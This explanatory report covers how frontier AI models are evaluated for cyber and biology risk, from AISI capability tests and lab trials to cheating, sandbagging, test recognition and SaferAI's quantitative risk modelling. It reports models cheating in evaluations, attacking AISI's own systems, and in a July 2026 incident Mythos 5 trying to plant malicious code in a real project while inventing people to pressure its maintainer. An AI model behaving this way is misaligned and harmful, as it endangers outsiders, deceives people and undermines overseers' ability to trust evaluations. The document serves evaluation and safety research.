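| Open-ended biology questions, compared with PhD-level experts | 40% below (2022) | 60% above |

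The last row gives relative differences. The experts answered 38% of the biology questions correctly, so a score 60% higher is about 61%. The report also found clear weaknesses. Models could retrieve the DNA sequences for a plasmid, a circular piece of DNA used in genetic engineering, but struggled to design a complete one. They rarely got far in realistic multi-stage attacks.

The second weakness did not last long. In April 2026 AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI allowed five attempts per task and up to 50 million tokens for each.

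The harder test was The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts with up to 100 million tokens each. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. It failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the result showed little about its ability to attack the equipment.

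AISI later received a newer saved version, or checkpoint, of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports that the checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

These samples are small. The 95% Wilson interval is about 11% to 60% for 3 successes in 10 and about 31% to 83% for 6 in 10, so the newer checkpoint's higher score on The Last Ones could easily be luck. Each interval also applies to only one network, so ten attempts at The Last Ones can't show how many other networks a model could break into. But a single complete attack proves that a model can carry one out, which is the criterion in most capability thresholds.

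AISI's ranges are also easier than many real targets. The model starts with access to the network, no one defends it, and setting off alarms has no consequences. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems, and says it can't be sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

To track progress, AISI estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes on AISI's hacking tasks. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. The horizon would grow nearly threefold in a year at the older rate and nearly sixfold at the newer one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5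 then did much better than either trend predicted, and AISI could not yet tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

The estimate of 4.7 months doesn't depend much on any one model, since leaving one out gives between 4.1 and 5.0 months. A bigger worry is that only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI had few human timings for those. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, so the test was no longer hard enough to find its limit.

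Other groups have reached similar figures. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data on software tasks. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, tested offensive hacking with the help of ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The agreement is reassuring, but Lyptus based its study on METR's method, so any flaw in that method would affect both studies.

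### How the budget changes the result

AISI calculated these horizons with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task so that it could compare new models with old ones. According to AISI, such limits used to matter little because older models soon got stuck and extra tokens rarely helped. Newer models can keep working productively for much longer.

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from the summer of 2026, reports that the estimated horizon of the best models rose from about 2 hours to about 14 when AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. Models solved about 8% of its hacking tasks only after using 10 million tokens or more, and no model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million. For models released over the previous year, the trend was also about 60% steeper at the higher limit, which would shorten a doubling time of eight months to five.

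The 14-hour figure needs some caution because the best models had probably gone beyond what the suite could measure well. In May, the longest task in the suite took an expert 12 hours, and AISI said that without the lower limit, success rates were too high to calculate a horizon.

A low token limit affects long tasks most. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in line with the time a person would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. A tester who sets a fixed limit may therefore conclude that a model can't do a long task when it only ran out of tokens.

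More tokens don't help everywhere. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran six models on five public benchmarks and added AISI's hacking data for an overlapping set of models. They made five attempts per task under each set of conditions, and compared scores at the usual published budget with scores at a larger one:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
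|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (work on a command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The small gains in software don't mean tokens are unimportant there, since the usual budgets were already large. The gain on FrontierMath is based on only 12 problems and varied widely between models.

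Feedback made a large difference on some tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model submit more answers raised its score by 25 points when it was told whether each answer was right, and by 9 points when it wasn't. Hackers get this kind of feedback all the time, because a break-in either works or fails, but someone growing cells may wait days to learn of a mistake. A tight budget is therefore likely to understate the danger more in hacking than in biology.

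McFadyen and colleagues also counted an attempt as a success if any of up to 999 submissions was correct. This measure is appropriate for an attacker who can keep trying, but it overstates how often an ordinary user would get the right answer with a single submission. They recommend reporting scores across a range of budgets to show what a model offers both a criminal with little money and a well-funded group.

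In July 2026 AISI found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI also found that the gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. That same month, AISI and CAISI tested another model, Kimi K3, and found it behind the leading closed American models. By then AISI had found models cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability, so a high score doesn't always mean that a model did the task as intended.

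### AI help in a real laboratory

Models do extremely well on biology tests. OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virology experts at troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that on the same kind of test, experts averaged 22% and the latest models scored 55–61% on their own. Novices with AI help scored only 28%, so much of the models' ability did not carry over to the people using them.

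Novices do benefit when the task is to write instructions. AISI found that novices with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 4.7 times the odds does not mean 4.7 times the chance. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded (an invented figure), 4.7 times the odds would mean that 54% of the AI group did.

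The main evidence on physical work comes from a trial by Active Site, a non-profit, in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 people with little laboratory experience took part. The researchers randomly gave 77 access to leading models, without the usual filters on dangerous answers, and gave the other 76 only the internet. In 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to find the right materials themselves.

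The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. In the AI group, 4 of 77 did (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. The researchers would have needed about 320 people in each group to detect even a true doubling from 6.6% by the usual statistical standards.

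Other measures suggest a modest benefit. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the comparison group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group also had higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical one by a factor of 1.42, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Even so, it makes a very large effect from those models unlikely.

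It isn't clear whether using the AI more would have helped. AISI says that novices in its laboratory studies were more likely to succeed if they interacted more with a model. But in the Active Site trial, heavier users did no better at cell culture, the only task with enough successes for the comparison.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) traces many of the failures in one task to participants using the wrong pieces of DNA or the wrong method. Many people had instead taken the trial as evidence that laboratory skill is hard to learn from text. In this task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA before joining them in the laboratory. The original data suggested that 56 people in the AI group had chosen correctly, but only 12 completed the task, so the laboratory work seemed to be the difficult part. The participants' notebooks and conversations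 showed that many of the 56 had ordered several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right pieces and the right method and so could have succeeded, and as many as 41% of them did.

The models had often given bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. This is a reason to expect more uplift from newer models, but it doesn't measure that uplift, because people with better advice may still be stopped by another obstacle. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review of the field, still relied on the Active Site trial and called the evidence on laboratory uplift mixed. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* has since introduced 100 tasks that require agents to interpret raw data from routine experiments. These tasks are closer to real laboratory work than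 an exam is, but they involve no hands-on work by a person.

The trial finished in August 2025, but by the time its results came out in February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both released newer models. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* argues that such trials can't keep up with commercial release schedules and should run separately, ideally every six months, to check whether the quicker tests can be trusted. It says a shortage of skilled people, especially in operations, is a bigger obstacle than money. It also advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them.

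## Checking that the test measured the right thing

A margin of error accounts for luck and the choice of tasks, but not for a fault in the test itself. If the student in the lock-picking exam had practised on the same twenty locks at home, or had copied the examiner's keys, a longer exam would have given a more precise score that was still wrong. Frontier models can similarly have been trained on the test's tasks, or obtain the answers. They may also perform below their ability, or behave differently because they recognise that they are being tested.

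| Fault | Sign | Remedy | Effect on the estimate of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked tasks | Much better scores on published tasks than on new ones of equal difficulty | Private or newly written tasks | Too high |
| Tasks that are too easy | Scores bunched near 100% | Harder tasks | Too low |
| Tasks unlike the real activity | Scores that don't match practical trials | Occasional trials of the real work | Often too high; too low if the test withholds help that an attacker would have |
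| Cheating | Forbidden shortcuts in the record of a run | Review of the records, repair of loopholes | Too high for ability; too low for misalignment if nobody notices |
| Deliberate underperformance | Failures at tasks that should be within the model's ability | More effort at elicitation | Too low |
| Recognition of the test | Remarks about being in a test | More realistic tests, narrower conclusions | Usually too low, sometimes too high |

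Errors that make the estimate too low are more dangerous, and they probably get less attention, because a developer has much more reason to double-check a score that would delay a release than one that would allow it.

### Leaked, easy and unrealistic tasks

Developers train models on much of the public internet, so a model may already have seen a published task and its solution. Suppose a model solves 70% of published hacking tasks but only 45% of new ones that experts find equally hard. Memorization probably explains much of the gap, and 45% is the better guide to what the model could do to an unfamiliar target.

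Answers can also leak during the test. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Poolside, describes weaknesses in all four agent benchmarks that Poolside used. Models could find solutions in project history left in the task files or on the web. Poolside repaired the files, then used an automated judge and manual review to look for cheating in its own runs.

When a developer compares a new model with an older one that it considers safe, the test can be too easy for the comparison to be useful. If both models score close to 100%, the results can't show how much more capable the new one is.

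Unrealistic tests can overstate or understate risk. Virology exams exaggerated how much models would help novices, and AISI's cyber ranges have no defenders, which makes attacks easier than they would be in reality. But a test may also forbid things a real attacker would do, such as asking an expert friend or trying again for months. Only a trial of the real activity shows which error is larger.

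### Models that cheat

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published on 21 July 2026, defines cheating as an action that is out of scope or breaks an explicit rule, and that gives the model a shortcut the task should not permit. The label doesn't imply that the model meant to deceive anyone. In AISI's hacking tests, common examples included searching the internet for the solution, attacking a system other than the target and probing the test software for the answer.

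AISI used another language model as a monitor to read the full record of each run and mark any cheating. Staff revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against cases they had found by hand to estimate how many it missed. The monitor still misses some cases, so AISI treats the results as lower bounds.

All five models in the study tried to cheat, though nobody had prompted them to. GPT-5.4 did so most often, in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. GPT-5.6 Sol followed with 12.6%, GPT-5.5 with 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 with 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview with 7.8%. AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it cheated, and thinks the way developers train a model matters more than its ability.

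Asking a model whether it cheated doesn't work well, because the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time and often presented it as allowed. Their written reasoning wasn't reliable evidence either. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning in 87% of cheating cases, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of the breach in 40%. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a set of long engineering tasks, avoids this problem by counting a run as an attempted exploit only if the model's commands show their purpose, whatever its reasoning contains. Language models read every run, and people checked each case that counted.

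AISI also reviews transcripts by hand for its published capability results. It knows of no successful cheating in those results, but its reviewers could have failed to recognise some tricks.

Even cheating that testers do catch can ruin a measurement. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it estimated the model's time horizon at a 50% success rate, where AISI uses 80%. The answer depended on how METR treated the cheating:

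| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. Counting every cheat as a failure assumes the model couldn't have done the task honestly, and counting them all as successes assumes it could. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks.

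In a hacking test, a model that breaks into the computer running the test hasn't solved the task, but it may have shown more hacking skill than the task required. Scoring it zero would then make it look less dangerous than it is.

Testers can close many loopholes in advance by attacking their own tests. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) describes a tool that automates this and found 219 flaws in ten popular agent benchmarks. The flaws fell into eight recurring types, so most were probably simple to repair.

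### Reading the whole transcript

A score of zero can mean that the model lacked the skill, ran out of tokens, refused to continue or faced a broken task. These causes have different implications for risk. A model that refused may still have the skill, and someone who finds a way around the refusal could use it. A broken task gives no information about the model's ability.

In an extreme case from AISI's cheating study, staff had accidentally set up a hacking task that was impossible to solve, so the model would have scored zero whatever it did. The transcript showed that the model had run code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own test systems. AISI says the attempt did no damage but could have succeeded against less secure systems.

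Nobody can read everything a model writes during a long attempt at a cyber range. AISI has released Transect, a tool that helps people follow an agent's work, choose which parts to examine closely and check their interpretation against the original record.

### Deliberate underperformance and test recognition

A model is sandbagging when it deliberately does badly in a dangerous-capability test. Testers can't yet detect this reliably. In December 2025 AISI published an exercise in which testers tried ten detection methods on models, some of which researchers had trained to underperform. The testers could not reliably identify those models. *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) found that a detector that works at first can fail once the people hiding a model's ability adapt to it.

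Other approaches have also had limited success. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reviews attempts to detect deception from a model's internal activity, and reports that their results vary between models and transfer poorly to new kinds of deception. Psychologists have a test for faked memory loss. On questions with two possible answers, someone who knows nothing gets about half right, so a patient who gets far fewer must know the answers and be avoiding them. But *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) reports that small language models told to underperform favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers.

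Most of this evidence comes from models that researchers instructed or trained to hide an ability. It shows that detection is difficult, but not how often frontier models underperform without being told or trained to. Because a model can hide a skill but can't easily fake one in a well-designed test, a low score is weaker evidence of safety than a high score is of danger.

Models recognise tests better than testers recognise underperformance. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use, and asked which were which. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.89 means that a model shown one transcript of each kind would rate the test transcript as more test-like about 89% of the time. Among the closed models, the newest from each developer scored highest.

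A model that recognises a test may behave well because it expects scrutiny, and so look safer than it is. It may also behave badly because it assumes nothing in the test is real, and so look more dangerous than it is. In a capability test, it may underperform or cheat.

The evidence on how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark that includes controlling simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes when its reasoning suggested it suspected a test, and in 39% when it didn't. This is only a correlation, because the episodes that aroused suspicion may have differed in other ways. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which changing a model's awareness of tests changed its behaviour, but also one in which adding or removing remarks about tests had little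 effect on open-weight models' answers.

Counting such remarks will miss some cases, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic reported such remarks in about 9% of Claude Opus 4.7's transcripts from one alignment evaluation, according to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026). The paper argues that developers should narrow their safety claims when behaviour differs between tests and real use. A developer could then say that its model behaved safely in tests the model could recognise, but not that it behaves safely in general.

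Hiding the signs of a test is difficult. In April 2026 AISI put an agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and tried to conceal where it was. The agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed part of the institute's recent research activity.

### The incident of July 2026

From 25 to 28 July 2026, AISI's testing put outsiders at risk. The institute was running seven models on an old cyber range and a new one to compare the two ranges. In 10 of the 122 runs, a model took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

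In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press the project's maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no real-world harm, but says that several attempts nearly succeeded and that vigilant people, rather than technical barriers, stopped them. The Record reports that models had also attacked real systems during evaluations by OpenAI and Anthropic, but without deceiving people.

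Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35. These counts are not reliable estimates of general rates, because most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent and the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

The models didn't break out of their sandbox. AISI had given them internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking in order to measure the models' full ability. It names several other factors that contributed:

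- The agents pursued the task persistently and kept looking for other routes when the obvious ones failed.
- The task was hard, and in some runs faulty instructions led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. Agents also misbehaved in some runs where the instructions were correct.
- Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. AISI had not thought this necessary for models with alignment training.
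- No monitoring system watched the runs as they happened. A general security alert exposed the activity on the morning of 28 July, three days after it began. Staff then stopped every run within an hour.

AISI had some warning, because its cheating study, published four days before the incident began, described a model that responded to an impossible task by using the open internet to attack AISI's systems. In *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control*, Obsolete praises AISI's thorough disclosure but asks why the institute was running such tests without better controls just after OpenAI had disclosed its own incident. The software developer Simon Willison found the outcome "entirely unsurprising" given the internet access and the disabled filters (Willison). AISI admits that it accepted the risk of internet access for earlier models and was too slow to reconsider as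 models improved.

### Replaying the incident in simulation

AISI then scanned around 40,000 older transcripts, as iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports, and began studying the behaviour in simulations without internet access. The fullest account, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 23 October. The researchers restarted Mythos 5 from a summary of its work just before the attack and added up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test.

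With more clarifications, Mythos 5 more often answered correctly when asked directly whether an attack would harm a real person. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. Adding an explicit instruction not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 runs. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic ran its own replays from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of them, compared with 0–13% for three other models.

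Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in motivated reasoning. They catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument about whether the maintainer was real, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. The model sometimes treated the date, 2026, as a sign of a simulation, although it really was 2026. Training that rewards finished tasks may have encouraged this habit, but the evidence for that is indirect. Such reasoning also makes monitoring harder, because a monitor that trusts a model's explanation may mistake an attack for a harmless exercise.

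The same study put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges to see whether they would attack outsiders:

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
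| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 scored the same, but their reasoning suggests different risks. If GPT-5.5 held back mainly because an attack looked too difficult, a more capable model with the same tendencies might attempt it.

Opus 5.5's zero is also hard to interpret because the newer Anthropic models raised the possibility of an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment. GPT-6 Astra's result may instead overstate its willingness to attack. In 89% of runs, its reasoning stated that its tool results were fabricated, so it may have attacked partly because it thought nobody could get hurt.

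That doesn't make Astra's attacks harmless. Mythos 5 had also concluded that its target was simulated, but the target was a real person. OpenAI has found signs in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic that models believe they are in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says its surroundings are not real.

### Realistic tests and their dangers

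A test with every filter on and no internet connection is fairly safe to run, but a low score may only reflect those restrictions. A criminal who steals a model, or finds a way around its filters, won't face the same restrictions. To learn what such a person could do, testers need to remove the filters and provide realistic tools, which also gives the model the means to cause real damage. This danger is greatest with the most capable models, which also most need testing.

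After the incident, AISI said it would add finer network controls to its cyber ranges and monitoring that can block forbidden actions during a run. It also planned to check that every task has a permitted solution, and to require a specific justification for internet access. On 1 October it published an update on these changes and the remaining work. It has since decided to run future evaluations without internet access, according to Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5*.

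Closing the internet connection protects outsiders but may lower scores, because the model can't look things up or download software as a real attacker could. Testers can put copies of common tools and websites inside the range. If they leave out something useful, the test will understate the model's ability, and if the copies are unconvincing, the model may recognise that it is being tested.

Clearer instructions interfere with a test much less than taking away the model's tools. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, used the ten simulated scenarios in which Astra had most often acted against outsiders. Under the usual instructions, it did so in 26 of 50 runs. When they added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it did so in 4 of 49. The added sentence leaves the model all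 its tools, so it shouldn't reduce what a test can show about the model's ability.

Astra also asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs in those scenarios. No human was there to answer, and the test software always replied that Astra should proceed using its best judgement. In 44% of runs, Astra treated this stock message as approval. Many evaluations use the same kind of reply, and testers could easily replace it with one that refuses permission for anything outside the task.

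But 4 runs in 49 is still about 8%, which is far too many if the runs can affect real people. AISI now says that containment should not depend on a model keeping to its limits. Testers who cut off internet access for that reason will have to allow for some ability that the safer test could not measure.

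## Estimating likelihood and damage from test results

Good tests show roughly what a model can do. To compare the model's risk with a set limit, analysts must also estimate how many people would misuse it, how often they would succeed and how much damage they would do. Records of harm from AI are scarce, so analysts break the path to harm into steps and use expert judgment where they have no data.

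SaferAI, the non-profit that scores company frameworks, made one of the first systematic attempts. In December 2025 Murray and colleagues published the general method, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack. The method has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios by attacker, target and type of attack.
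2. Split each scenario into the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance of success at each stage and the damage per success.
3. Estimate these numbers for a world without AI.
4. Choose key risk indicators, such as benchmark scores.
5. Ask experts what each score implies for each number.
6. Combine the estimates into a range for the total risk.

### From a threat to a list of stages

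SaferAI classifies attackers on a five-level scale from the research institute RAND, which runs from hobbyists to the best hacking units of nation states. Its categories of targets are based on official American and British lists of critical infrastructure. Attackers, targets and types of attack can be combined in 560 ways. SaferAI removed unrealistic combinations, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded defence sites, and favoured attacks that had been common. After consulting four security experts over several rounds, it settled on nine scenarios.

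The stages of each attack come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts hackers' methods into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network or moving from one computer to another. A tactic belongs in the risk model only if failing at it would stop the attack.

It is hard to know how finely to divide an attack into stages. Narrow stages are easier to match to a test and show where AI helps most. But a detailed breakdown can leave out routes that an expert would have allowed for in a broader estimate, and two experts may imagine different methods for the same narrow stage.

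If the attacker must succeed at every stage, the stages form an AND gate:

P(all succeed) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

The p for each stage must be the chance of success for attackers who have already passed the earlier stages. Suppose half of all hacking groups can pass every stage and the other half can pass none. Half the groups pass the first stage and half pass the second, so multiplying those two rates gives 25%. The actual chance of passing both is 50%, because every group that passes the first stage also passes the second.

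If any one of several routes is enough, they form an OR gate. The formula multiplies the chances of failure and subtracts the result from 1:

P(at least one succeeds) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

In an invented example, a group gets into a network 20% of the time through phishing (tricking someone with a fake message) and 37.5% of the time through a software flaw. If it tries both and the outcomes are independent, it gets in 1 − 0.8 × 0.625 = 50% of the time. Sometimes an attacker can try only one route, because a failed attempt would expose the attacker. SaferAI calls this a CHOICE gate, and the chance of getting in is the chosen route's chance of success.

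### A ransomware example

Suppose that 100 criminal groups each make four ransomware attempts a year, and that a successful attack costs the victim $2 million on average. These figures, and those below, are invented. To succeed, a group must get into the network, gain an administrator's powers, spread to other computers and lock the files. Without AI, its chances of completing these stages are 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3, so 3% of attempts succeed. Of the 400 attempts a year, 12 are expected to succeed, for a total loss of $24 million.

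The groups then get an AI model without safeguards. It saves them enough time for six attempts a year and helps a little at every stage. For example, their phishing messages improve and work 36% of the time instead of 20%, which raises the chance of getting in from 0.5 to 0.6.

| Input or result (invented figures) | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Attempts per group a year | 4 | 6 | 1.5 |
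| Chance of getting in | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Chance of gaining an administrator's powers | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Chance of spreading | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Chance of locking the files | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.33 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 3% | 7.2% | 2.4 |
| Successful attacks a year | 12 | 43.2 | 3.6 |
| Expected loss a year | $24 million | $86.4 million | 3.6 |

The model adds $62.4 million of harm a year. No stage improves by more than a third, but the four improvements together raise the success rate 2.4-fold. The number of attacks also rises 1.5-fold, so losses rise 3.6-fold (1.5 × 2.4).

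More attempts alone would have added $12 million, and a higher success rate alone $33.6 million. The remaining $16.8 million comes from the extra attempts also succeeding more often, so it belongs to both causes. SaferAI divides such overlaps using Shapley values, a method from game theory for splitting a joint result among contributors. It applies them to logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. In the example, the number of attempts accounts for ln 1.5 / ln 3.6 = 32% of the rise and the success rate for 68%.

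A defender can use the same table to compare remedies. If faster detection reduced the attacker's chance of locking the files from 0.4 to 0.3, the expected loss would fall by a quarter, to $64.8 million.

### Asking experts what a score means

A security expert may know how often ransomware groups get into networks, but there are no data on how that rate changes when the groups have a model that scores 60% on a hacking test. The second column of such a table therefore has to come largely from judgment.

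SaferAI considered 24 hacking benchmarks for its key risk indicators and chose two. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag tasks, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. The best models of late 2025 solved around 55–60% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench, so both could still measure improvement. Neither benchmark measures a model's ability to deceive people, although one of the nine scenarios depends mainly on deception.

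For each benchmark task, the experts assume that it is the hardest task an AI model can solve reliably (more than nine times in ten) and that attackers have full access to the model. They then estimate, for example, a group's chance of getting into a network. Five tasks of increasing difficulty give five points on a curve, from which analysts can read off an estimate for any score in between.

For each point, an expert gives a three-point estimate, consisting of the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value and a best guess. The expert also states how likely the range is to contain the true value. Asking for the extremes as well as a best guess can reduce overconfidence. The experts first work alone, then discuss their reasons in a workshop run by superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. Afterwards they revise their estimates privately and don't have to agree.

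This is a form of expert elicitation, which the NRC also uses for nuclear plants, according to *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier SaferAI paper. It takes a lot of work, because for one ransomware scenario with ten inputs and five levels of ability, each expert must give 50 estimates with reasons, then do a second round. SaferAI approached 43 security experts for it, and nine agreed.

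The quality of their answers varied. One expert gave a value that was a third of the no-AI baseline, apparently without noticing the baseline. Another gave the same answer for the easiest and the hardest tasks. Experts who know that others disagree should probably give wider ranges, but some did this consistently and others hardly at all. The experts also disagreed far more about the number of attackers and the size of the damage than about probabilities, which may be partly because a probability can't exceed 1.

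### From single numbers to a range

SaferAI combines the estimates using a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each box is an uncertain quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity affects another. Each box holds a set of probabilities for every combination of states of the boxes that point to it.

Suppose, with invented figures, that testers are 80% sure a model can raise the attackers' success rate to 7.2%, and think that otherwise it leaves the rate at 3%. The network gives an overall rate of 0.8 × 7.2% + 0.2 × 3% = 6.36%. A Bayesian network can also work backwards from evidence. If one attempt with the model succeeded, the testers' confidence that it can raise the rate to 7.2% would rise from 80% to 0.8 × 7.2% / 6.36% = 91%.

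SaferAI's network has the benchmark scores at the top, with arrows to the inputs they affect. SaferAI left out many possible arrows to keep the number of estimates manageable, so the network can calculate the overall chance of success but not how failure at one stage changes the chances at another. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) also recommends Bayesian networks, partly because analysts can update them as incidents occur. It notes that few people have used them for AI risk.

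The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation thousands of times with different plausible inputs. Suppose the experts in the ransomware example are 90% sure of each of these ranges:

| Input with AI (invented figures) | Low | Best guess | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 67 | 100 | 150 |
| Attempts per group a year | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Chance of getting in | 0.48 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
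| Chance of gaining an administrator's powers | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.63 |
| Chance of spreading | 0.48 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Chance of locking the files | 0.32 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Loss per success | $1 million | $2 million | $4 million |

The computer picks a value for each input, with values near the best guess more likely. One run might have 80 groups making seven attempts each, chances of 0.55, 0.5, 0.65 and 0.4, and a loss of $3 million per success, which gives an expected loss of $120 million a year. If the errors are independent and each input is as likely to be double its best guess as half of it, 90% of the runs will fall between about $32 million and $236 million. The middle result is still $86 million, but the average is about $104 million because the runs with the largest losses raise it.

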